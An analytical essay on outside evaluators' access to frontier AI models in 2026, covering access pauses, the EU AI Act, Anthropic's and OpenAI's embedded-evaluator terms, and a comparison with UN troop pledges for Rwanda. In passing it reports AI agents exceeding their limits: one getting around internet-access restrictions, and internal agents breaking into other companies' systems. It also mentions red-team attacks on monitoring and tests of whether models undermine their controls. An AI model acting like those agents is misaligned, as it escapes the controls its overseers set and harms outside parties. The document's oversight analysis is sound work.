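OpenAI's September pause, also for safety, went further. The company stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. Any outside test that needed those models with tools would have had to stop too. Because OpenAI also paused its own use, it was not shutting testers out to free chips for its own training. When a company cites safety for stopping outside tests, a useful check is whether it also stops training the model or delays its release. If it does neither, the stoppage takes time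 from testers but barely affects the company.

### When Washington asked developers to wait

AISI lost more access through politics than through the pauses. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, forcing the company to suspend access. The government had lifted the controls by 30 June, and AISI was testing Mythos 5 again within a month. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI, although similar American bodies had access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* calls this the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of testing before a release, but Anthropic had also done so with Claude 3 in 2024. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had received Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave ITPro no explanation.

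Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra before its release a few weeks earlier, unless US authorities had finished their own tests first.

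The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The two companies had released the new models on 22 September, 19 days earlier. If they complied with the request, AISI could test those models only after the public had them. The delay was short, but it lasted until AISI's findings could no longer change the release.

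In October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was confident this would continue but told reporters that a country that relies on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). The companies had reason to comply with the request because the US government can restrict their exports, while Britain could not penalize them for withholding a model.

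### Where law gives a right of access

Britain still has to persuade companies to give AISI access to their models. By November 2024 the government had promised legislation to support AISI's powers, but two years later Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. At the end of November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered developers AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. He also wants an international agreement that lets independent experts check how developers manage risks. He hopes the G20 countries will sign it in November 2027, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

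The European Commission has had stronger powers since August 2026. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets it evaluate general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this when it cannot tell from a company's documents whether the company is obeying the law, or when it wants to investigate serious risks across the EU. It can demand access to the model through the developer's software interface or other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

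A company with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million. If it thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the Commission will impose that fine, the expected penalty (F in the inequality for the release decision) is €60 million, little more than one day's revenue. That could still be enough to persuade the company to give testers routine access, which costs it much less, but perhaps not to accept a long delay.

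The Act does not require a developer to wait for the Commission's evaluation before releasing a model, so it cannot guarantee the early access that companies discussed at Bletchley. It is also unclear how quickly the Commission could get a model if the developer went to court, or whether it has enough skilled staff to test one thoroughly. A developer could avoid some of the pressure by launching in Europe later than elsewhere, though it would lose European sales while it waited.

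American law offers less for now. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, too late for the models developers are training today. An audit may also only check whether a company followed its own procedures, without giving anyone a model to test before release. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act contains an access clause, but it won't bind developers unless Congress passes the bill. The Associated Press notes that developers can limit the access of the private evaluators they invite, including those who now work on site, or do without their evaluations altogether.

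## Evaluators placed inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

A tester who gets a finished model shortly before release can find out what the model does, but learns much less about how the company trained it or whether staff missed warnings. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both backed deeper access for embedded evaluators. Both companies had announced terms by mid-November, and OpenAI's were much narrower.

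### Two promises on one day

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on every leading AI company to give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators" in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The evaluators would check that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its models and how it trains them. He wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing to this step now". He cited a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. He called the evaluators "permanent" in a later passage, which is quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

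Sam Altman replied the same day. He called employee-like access for independent evaluators "a great idea" (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). He also said OpenAI would adopt it, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

"Employee-like" access was imprecise, because an engineer on a training run can see the code and the data but someone in sales can't. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes a more exact definition that METR proposed in October. Evaluators would ideally have access "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", including the training code and the company's simulation tools.

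By then, OpenAI had published its own expectations for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 22 September the company listed four areas to test and seven principles to follow. One principle gives the company time to fix what assessors find before they publish it. The delay is sensible for a security hole that attackers could exploit, but it needs a time limit, or the company could hold a finding back by never finishing the fix.

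Publication was also the hard part of the negotiations. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that the information companies guard most closely can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risks. Another source said that Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks.

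### What Anthropic gave METR

Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR's access had begun. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

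Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR can tell readers what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether METR thinks the removal was justified, without revealing the material.

METR has no access at all to the same three categories: customer data, legal advice and architecture. The first two exclusions are easy to defend, but the third is harder because architecture can affect safety directly. For example, if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, anyone monitoring the model would need to know. METR might notice the effect in its tests, but it would have to work out the cause without seeing the design.

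METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is building a system of three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | narrow investigations | only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | more information | no approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can dispute the redactions in public | none |
| Third | employee-like | similar to the second tier | METR |

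SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider widening SecureBio's access and publication rights afterwards. Until then, Anthropic can block the whole review, as OpenAI could under its older testing contracts.

METR had already criticised Anthropic in public. In May 2026 it reviewed the automated research section of an Anthropic risk report and wrote that it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion" (METR, 2026). It objected to a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on, partly because of the sample size and how the questions were framed. Five months later Anthropic gave METR its highest tier of access. That is some evidence that Anthropic was not looking for a friendly reviewer, but the no-veto term will not be properly tested until a finding harms Anthropic's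 interests, for example by delaying a release.

### Accenture and the question of who pays

Anthropic named Accenture, a large consultancy, as its first embedded evaluator in September. Accenture is to run the work through Faculty, its specialist AI firm, which will evaluate models, attack them to expose weaknesses, and check whether they behave as intended. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Anthropic and Accenture were already doing business together, and have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025.

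In an open letter, a group of evaluators objected to such arrangements, arguing that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the company it assesses. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the standard that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could probably meet that standard, since one AI developer is unlikely to account for much of its revenue, and still fail the stricter one in the letter. A critical report could harm the joint business even if Accenture would easily survive the loss.

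The nonprofits avoid this conflict but have less money. Anthropic has discussed pilots in which the nonprofits would cover their own costs. "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" asked Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). An evaluator that refuses the developer's money protects its independence but can grow only as fast as its donors allow, while Accenture can hire more people whenever Anthropic orders more work.

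### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October, two days after its president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord. Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack in July, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems.

OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". They dispute this, and said in a joint letter that they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond what their jobs required. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could still see because of an IT error, and had reported it within minutes. Balesni had worked with executives and the board on an agreement between companies to keep AI reasoning comprehensible.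 He said he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he "was speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

OpenAI denied that it had punished people for talking to evaluators. It told CNBC that the three had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information, and said publicly that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Most of the detail comes from the researchers and from Koch, who wrote his commentary with two others and works to help AI whistleblowers speak out. OpenAI has not published evidence for its version. A company has to be able to act against staff who mishandle secrets, but outsiders can't tell whether these three did.

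Whoever is right, the effect on other employees is the same. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their phones for messages to outsiders. Access to staff is of little use to an evaluator if the staff think they could lose their jobs for answering honestly.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses their inner workings. OpenAI said all four would get access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out common protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication, but each assessor has its own subject.

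| Assessor | What it examines | Period or run | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls | six people for four months | OpenAI supplies what the tests need |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests, run after a model's main training | six weeks from early December | OpenAI pays |
| METR | misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | within "agreed" resources |
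| Goodfire | the inner workings of models during training | training runs, as the work progresses | Goodfire brings its own analysis platform |

Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subversion, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. For the first claim, OpenAI will provide selected models, including unreleased ones, saved versions from different points in training, training data, and the behaviours that its monitors flagged. METR can set its own priorities within the one training run it examines. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second METR study, which would test OpenAI's monitoring.

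Transluce will work with a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally, and can read their raw reasoning. It can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises a public list of what Transluce requested and what OpenAI declined, which is useful because it would let outsiders see any refusals.

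Goodfire's role is the least like an outside audit. It will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

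Apollo's assessors may speak only with employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If any other employee approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI also approves the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

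Another rule lets Apollo publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it, which OpenAI calls attestation, or if Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week in August. Apollo would ask OpenAI to attest to this. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records, provided that its agreed access covered them. If it did not, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined an attestation and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it most restricts the reporting of facts that only an employee would disclose.

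OpenAI's redaction right is much wider than Anthropic's. OpenAI can redact intellectual property and "other non-public information" from Transluce's report, and nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public. Transluce also cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious gap because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's internal ones.

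There are some checks on this power. OpenAI has agreed not to redact a finding from Apollo's work merely because it is unfavourable, and both Apollo and Transluce can tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as essential to the agreement. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can take the dispute from its contact to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go directly to the committee. The committee, which has authority over OpenAI but is part of its governance, will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings.

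### The terms against the promises

| | Promised on 12 September | Anthropic's terms with METR | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | ongoing | under way since October | four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce, with more work planned |
| Systems | employee-like access | close to that of risk assessment staff, with three categories excluded | agreed models, training runs and documents |
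| Staff | as an employee would have | staff encouraged to share information | authorised staff, with others on request |
| Safety practices | check that the company follows them | METR assesses them in general | selected tests, monitors and claims |
| Incidents | report them | METR can publish findings without a veto | only within each assessor's subject |
| Redactions | not part of the promise as quoted | narrow categories | confidential or non-public information |

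Within five weeks, Anthropic had delivered most of what Amodei promised. OpenAI has not yet delivered what Altman endorsed. Transluce, one of OpenAI's assessors, writes that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access".

OpenAI's critics mostly object to the scope. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which carries the NPR report, also quotes Korbak calling Altman's September statement "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Korbak had lost his job at OpenAI six weeks earlier, so he is not a neutral judge, but he had been the contact for outside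 evaluators and knew what they needed.

Mowshowitz is more generous and welcomes the programme because OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners for valuable work. He hopes that the pilots lead to something larger. He also notes that OpenAI presented them as a way to meet the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The Accord is easier to satisfy than the pledge because an independent auditor or evaluator is enough.

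Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, argues that an investigation cannot be independent if OpenAI has the final say on much of what assessors investigate. It cites a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment is "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed.

OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations. It told NPR that it expected to deepen these relationships over time and to share what it learned. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that its researchers use. OpenAI has a point about standards, and Anthropic also says that the rules for access, reporting and funding are unsettled. But OpenAI had examples to follow. Anthropic's terms had been public for a month, METR had published proposals on private staff interviews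 and timely publication, and the AI Evaluator Forum had a standard for minimum operating conditions, which Transluce will use to document its pilot. The lack of a standard explains why OpenAI might start small, but not why assessors need approval to talk to an employee who approaches them.

In terms of the release decision, both companies made the same promise when it required no sacrifice, then faced the same threat to their trade secrets. Reputation was their main reason to keep the promise. Reputation was enough to make OpenAI match Anthropic's announcement on the same day, but not to make it match Anthropic's terms two months later, when the differences were in footnotes and definitions that few people would read.

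Neither arrangement had become law by December. In his November essay, Amodei proposes embedded evaluators as one of five elements of future legislation, and describes Anthropic's measures as first steps that the company hopes to formalise "over time". OpenAI's programme had barely started. Transluce's six weeks run until about mid-January 2027, and Apollo's four months would end in mid-March at the earliest, assuming they began on the day of the announcement.

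### The evaluators' own time

Evaluators are scarce, as is access to the developers' secrets and chips. A handful of small organisations do most of the evaluation work, and their workload has suddenly grown much larger.

The Hugging Face inquiry shows how limited their coverage can be. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, carried it out. They first had two days on site at OpenAI, and two more invitations brought the total to six days. There was so much material that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

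If all three investigators attended on all six days, OpenAI's largest known incident received 18 person-days of outside attention on site. California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit, according to ITPro, that it was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" at OpenAI. At the same rate, all 80 would take 1,440 person-days, or 240 working days (about a year) for a team of six. Many of the incidents were probably smaller and would need less time, but this estimate excludes report writing.

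METR's commitments overlap. In March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's list of its work. METR also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. By early October, it was investigating the break-ins by Anthropic's models. It now has six people inside Anthropic and at least one assessment to run at OpenAI.

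Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, doubts that six people can audit a company like Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that evaluators with employee-level access will also face an employee's volume of documents, and that the team will spend most of its capacity keeping up with them. He also argues that the banking comparison counts against Anthropic, because large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of procedure. Krell would judge the programme by whether the number of evaluators grows as the models become more capable.

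Apollo is sending as many people to OpenAI's programme as METR has at Anthropic, and three other organisations are also taking part. OpenAI may therefore have more outsiders on site than Anthropic for four months. The evaluators at OpenAI will work on narrower questions, which may suit a small team better than trying to follow the whole company.

More staff would not solve everything, because the science of evaluation is also immature. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to get results that are of much use outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that results become less reliable as evaluators move from a single model to many agents working together. The Hugging Face attack involved many agents working together.

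### Two investigations in one week

An evaluator that serves competing developers can't freely move its staff to wherever they are most needed. Someone who has spent months inside Anthropic knows things OpenAI would like to learn, and has seen unpublished research that could influence their advice elsewhere, even unintentionally. Both companies would have reason to object if that person moved from one to the other. OpenAI could refuse them under its right to screen Transluce's staff for confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and METR could expect similar concerns.

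In a hypothetical example, an evaluator has six investigators, and each investigation takes 60 person-days. If all six can work on the same incident, they finish in ten working days. If three may work only at company A and the other three only at company B, an investigation takes 20 working days.

| | One incident | Incidents at both companies in the same week |
|---|---|---|
| All six can work at either company | 10 days | 20 days each, or 10 for the first and 20 for the second |
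| Three can work only at each company | 20 days | 20 days each |

The separation guarantees each company three investigators, whatever happens at the other. But every investigation takes 20 days, even when half of the investigators have no incident to work on. Without the separation, the evaluator can investigate a single incident faster, but if both companies have incidents at the same time, it must either delay both reports or put one company first.

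Anthropic and OpenAI are more likely to need outside investigators at the same time than chance would suggest, because one company's incident makes the others search their own records. ITPro notes that the Hugging Face revelations set off a wave of admissions elsewhere. Within eleven days in July 2026, OpenAI discovered its agents' attack, two outside testers' evaluations ran into trouble, and Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins. Even if the timing were independent, and each company needed an outside investigation in 12 weeks of the year, the two would overlap in about three weeks (12 × 12 ÷ 52 = 2.8).

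METR published its findings on OpenAI in August and was still investigating Anthropic in early October. The Anthropic investigation may have been queued behind the OpenAI one, but it may also have started later for other reasons or simply taken longer.

More evaluators would shorten the wait, and both companies are adding them. Anthropic is in early talks with several organisations, including Hugging Face. But new groups need time to learn the work, and an investigator who arrives after an incident still needs clearance, equipment and an introduction to the company's systems. METR's six people at Anthropic already have all of these and could start the same day. Their routine assessments would stop while they investigated, possibly just as Anthropic was deciding whether to release its next model.

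## Troops pledged to the United Nations, and Rwanda in 1994

AI developers made most of their promises recently, so few have been tested in an emergency. Governments have been promising troops to the United Nations for much longer, and in May 1994 the UN asked for them during the genocide in Rwanda.

The UN has no army, so when the Security Council, its 15-member body for peace and security, authorises a peacekeeping mission, the Secretary-General has to ask governments for soldiers. The UN's founders planned a firmer arrangement. Article 43 of the UN Charter provides for agreements to make national forces available when the Council calls for them, but governments never concluded any, as the Congressional Research Service's *A U.N. Rapid Reaction Force* explains.

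### A list of units that governments might send

In 1993 a UN team began to build a looser arrangement, the Standby Arrangements System. Governments told the UN which units they could provide, how quickly, and under what conditions. The units stayed at home and trained to UN guidelines. According to the Joint Inspection Unit (1995), the UN's inspectors, the system divided contributions into blocks of different sizes so that small countries could take part.

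The UN expected units to arrive within seven days to four weeks of a request, depending on their function, and to serve for six months. Each government promised to keep troops ready but could decide case by case whether to send them. In a study of the Rwanda mission, Laegreid counts the list of pledged units as an improvement because it gave UN staff a clearer view of what might be available, though it did not guarantee any troops.

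The standby system was also unfinished when the UN needed troops for Rwanda. In a statement on 3 May 1994, the UN Security Council (1994) noted that the Secretary-General intended to devise standby arrangements and called the units "a possible contribution" to a mission. Nineteen governments had by then undertaken to keep troops on standby, but none signed a formal memorandum until Jordan did in January 1995, so the promises in place during the Rwanda crisis were informal.

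### From the first killings to full strength

The UN Assistance Mission for Rwanda (UNAMIR) had been in the country since late 1993 to monitor a peace agreement between the government and a rebel army, the Rwandan Patriotic Front. An independent inquiry for the United Nations (1999) found that the officers who planned the mission wanted 4,500 troops. UN staff doubted that the Security Council would approve so many, and the Secretary-General asked for 2,548. The United States had suggested sending 100.

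On 6 April 1994 a plane carrying the presidents of Rwanda and Burundi crashed at Kigali, the Rwandan capital. Members of the presidential guard, other soldiers and militias began murdering Tutsi, the country's main minority, and moderate Hutu. Over the next three months they killed between 500,000 and one million people. They also killed ten Belgian peacekeepers, and Belgium withdrew its battalion, the strongest in the mission. On 21 April the Council cut UNAMIR to 270 people. Eight days later the Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, asked the Council to reconsider, and on 17 May it authorised 5,500 troops.

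The United Nations' *Historical Background* gives the mission's strength for most of the dates in this table. The June figure comes from a letter Boutros-Ghali wrote to the Council.

| Date in 1994 | UN military personnel in Rwanda |
|---|---|
| Before 6 April | 2,165, plus 321 observers |
| 20 April | 1,515, plus 190 observers |
| Early May | 444, including all ranks |
| 18 June | 503, including 124 observers |
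| Early August | fewer than 500 troops, plus observers |
| October | 5,500 |

Boutros-Ghali had planned to deploy the whole force within a month. A month after the vote, the mission had 59 more people than in early May, and some of those may have been observers returning from Nairobi. It had 354 troops, or 6 percent of the 5,500 authorised. The war ended on 18 July, when the Patriotic Front, which controlled most of the country, declared a ceasefire. Human Rights Watch's *Acknowledging Genocide* dates the new force's arrival to late July. The UN eventually got every soldier the Council had authorised, so a record that ignored dates would show full delivery, even though almost none of the new troops arrived during the emergency they were requested for.

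The Council caused part of this delay itself. It took almost three weeks to answer Boutros-Ghali's request, and then released only a small part of the force. The United States held back the rest under PDD-25, a directive it had just adopted that set strict conditions for supporting peacekeeping missions. The Independent's *America hampers dispatch of UN troops for Rwanda* reports that Rwanda could expect only 500 extra troops and 150 observers immediately. Before the others could go, Boutros-Ghali had to show progress towards a ceasefire, the consent of both sides, a timetable, a military strategy and commitments of troops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rwanda ‘Genocide’ Angers, Frustrates U.N. Chief* (1994). The last condition meant that he had to recruit soldiers for a force that the Council had not fully agreed to send. The Council endorsed a faster deployment on 8 June.

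### What governments offered

Boutros-Ghali had written to African heads of state on 30 April, before there was any mandate for a larger force, and his staff approached more than 50 governments. At a press conference on 25 May he said he had "begged them to send troops" and had failed. Ghana, Ethiopia and Senegal had agreed to send 2,200 soldiers between them, but he had no firm offers of equipment or transport.

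By 19 June even those 2,200 were in doubt. The United Nations' *Letter dated 19 June 1994 from the Secretary-General* (1994) lists the battalions from Ghana and Senegal as unconfirmed, along with these other offers:

| Government | Offer | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | infantry battalion | none stated; fully equipped |
| Ghana, Senegal | one infantry battalion each | unconfirmed; someone else must equip them |
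| Zambia, Zimbabwe | one infantry battalion each | someone else must equip them |
| Congo, Malawi, Mali, Nigeria | one infantry company each | someone else must equip them |
| Italy, Netherlands | one aircraft each | not to fly into Rwandan airspace |
| United Kingdom | 50 trucks | none stated |
| United States | 50 armoured personnel carriers | none stated |
| France | 20 million francs to equip 200 Senegalese soldiers | paid directly to Senegal |

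Australia, Canada, Romania and Russia had shown interest in sending medical, communications or transport units but had not committed. None of the governments that could have sent fully trained and equipped units had offered any.

In his *Supplement to An Agenda for Peace*, published in January 1995, Boutros-Ghali wrote that none of the 19 governments on the standby list had agreed to contribute troops for Rwanda. The Joint Inspection Unit and the Congressional Research Service both repeat his statement. If he was right, the African offers came from governments that were not on the list at the time, so the UN got more from countries that had made no pledge than from those that had.

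### Which obstacles a better pledge could have removed

A better pledge could have helped most with equipment. At the end of May, Ghana was prepared to send troops immediately, but they had to wait for armoured vehicles from other countries. The United States planned to begin flying its 50 armoured carriers to Uganda on 24 June, more than five weeks after the Council's vote. The soldiers would then need training on vehicles they had never used. UN staff also had no firm offers of supply units and expected to have to extend a civilian contract from the mission in Somalia.

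The UN could have arranged much of this in advance, because the countries willing to go were largely not the ones with equipment. Suppose half the governments on a list are willing to join a given mission and half have fully equipped units. A quarter of the governments can send a usable unit if willingness and equipment are unrelated, but none can if the willing half is exactly the unequipped half, and the list looks the same in both cases. A pledge that paired each infantry battalion with a particular donor's vehicles and aircraft would let the UN use the willing half, provided the donors delivered. Donors might lend vehicles more readily than they would send soldiers, since lending them does not endanger their own troops.

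If their equipment had been ready, the 2,200 soldiers might have reached Rwanda in early June, bringing UNAMIR to about 2,500 peacekeepers. The inquiry thought a force of that size should have been able to stop the massacres, or at least limit them, when they began in April. By June the killing had gone on for two months, so having the equipment earlier would have helped less than having an effective force in April.

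Better pledge terms would have done less to ease domestic fear of casualties. The deaths of American and Pakistani peacekeepers in Somalia in 1993 had made the United States and UN officials much more cautious. Belgium left after losing ten soldiers and then campaigned for the whole mission to withdraw, and Bangladesh indicated that it might leave too. Belgium and Bangladesh already had troops in Rwanda under an agreed mandate, which is a stronger commitment than a place on a standby list. A government that refused to send troops despite a signed pledge might have been embarrassed, but probably less than if its soldiers had died.

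The most powerful countries could move quickly when they wanted to. Within hours of the plane crash, France launched an operation to evacuate foreigners. On 22 June the Council authorised Operation Turquoise, a French-led mission to protect civilians, and it began the next day. Thousands of soldiers were now available, after UN staff had spent more than a month looking for troops. The inquiry thought it unfortunate that the UN's own mission could not have had these resources.

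Turquoise was easier for France to take part in than UNAMIR. France commanded it and could plan its own exit, and the Council gave it wider powers to use force. The UN mission offered participating countries much less control. The countries in Turquoise also paid for it themselves, so money cannot have been the main obstacle to their joining UNAMIR. The Patriotic Front strongly opposed the French presence, and five Council members abstained from the vote to authorize it, so the French forces were not a straightforward substitute for neutral peacekeepers.

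Most governments that refused to send troops to UNAMIR did not need them for an emergency of their own and could have spared a battalion. There was some competition for troops, since the UN was running 17 operations and Boutros-Ghali spoke of donor fatigue. But these governments valued the lives and political support they might lose more than their share of what the mission could achieve, and they faced no penalty for refusing. An AI crisis would be different if every developer wanted its chips back at once. A developer asked for compute would also be risking money and its lead over competitors rather than its employees' lives, so a payment or a fine could do more to change its decision.

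A stricter pledge would also have attracted fewer governments. In 1994 the United States supported the standby system but would not commit particular units to it, and Germany later refused too. Governments had provided no troops under Article 43, which required much more of them. The UN could have either a long list of troops that governments were free to withhold or a short, possibly empty, list of troops it could count on.

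### A longer list and other reforms

Governments kept joining the system after the failure in Rwanda. By May 1995, 41 countries had signed up or said they were willing to, offering about 72,000 personnel. By the end of October, the United Nations (1995) had confirmed commitments from 47 countries for 55,000 personnel, ten times the force the Council had authorised for Rwanda. Most were infantry, and only some came with equipment and logistic support. The growth was therefore mainly in the kind of troops that African governments had already been prepared to offer in 1994. Governments gave up little by joining, since they could still refuse every call.

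In January 1995 Boutros-Ghali proposed a smaller, more reliable reserve. Its units, perhaps of battalion size, would stay in their own countries but train to the same standards, use compatible equipment and hold joint exercises. The United States objected that such a force would reduce its flexibility and could make it harder to respond to other crises. The Council preferred to improve the existing list.

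The Netherlands went further and proposed a permanent brigade of soldiers recruited and employed by the UN itself, at an initial cost of $250 million to $300 million a year. No government could have withheld these soldiers once the Council had voted to send them. But the Council would still have had to vote, and in 1994 it took almost three weeks to decide and then held back most of the force. If the users of a reserve own it, no pledger can refuse to supply it, but whoever decides when to use it can still leave it idle.

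Governments chose a Danish proposal that let each of them decide separately whether to join a mission. Denmark and several partners set up SHIRBRIG, a multinational brigade of about 4,000 to 5,000 troops with a permanent planning staff near Copenhagen. Its members trained together, which addressed the problem of units that had never met. The brigade's one large deployment began in 2000, when it helped monitor the ceasefire between Ethiopia and Eritrea. That was a much safer task than Rwanda, because both governments had agreed to stop fighting. SHIRBRIG later supplied mostly planners and headquarters staff, and its members closed it in 2009.

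In 2000 the Brahimi report, by a panel under the former Algerian foreign minister Lakhdar Brahimi, recommended that the Council leave a resolution for a large mission in draft until the Secretary-General had firm commitments of troops. It also set deployment targets of 30 days for a traditional mission and 90 days for a complex one. Waiting for commitments would reveal any shortage before the vote and stop the Council from announcing a force that existed only on paper. In 1994, though, the rule might only have postponed the vote of 17 May, since Boutros-Ghali did not have the troops. A decade after the genocide, the Humanitarian Practice Network's *The UN and the Rwanda genocide* judged that the reforms were impressive but that the same divergent interests and institutional constraints remained.

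In 2015 the UN replaced the old list with the Peacekeeping Capability Readiness System, which ranks pledged units by how close they are to being ready to deploy. A government first registers a unit and its equipment. The unit moves up a level after UN staff visit and assess it, and again after the government and the UN work out the details of a deployment. At the highest level, the government commits to deploying the unit within 60 days of a request, and the UN can pay part of the cost of maintaining the unit's equipment while it waits.

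The visits are the most useful change for anyone designing a reserve of compute. An inspector who sees a battalion without vehicles can report it long before an emergency, and an auditor could similarly check whether a developer had set its chips aside. The payment also helps with the cost of waiting. But a government can still refuse to send its soldiers into a dangerous war, even after the UN has inspected the unit and helped to maintain it.

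### The EU battlegroups

The European Union's battlegroups show how the division of costs can stop governments from deploying even a well-prepared force. Since 2007, EU governments have taken turns keeping forces of about 1,500 soldiers ready for six months at a time, normally with two groups on duty. The rota solves one problem with the UN's list, because everyone knows in advance whose turn it is. Yet in the first 15 years, the EU did not deploy any battlegroup as such.

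One reason was that the governments on duty had to pay most of the cost of a deployment. The EU could deploy a battlegroup only if its members agreed unanimously, so those governments could also block it.

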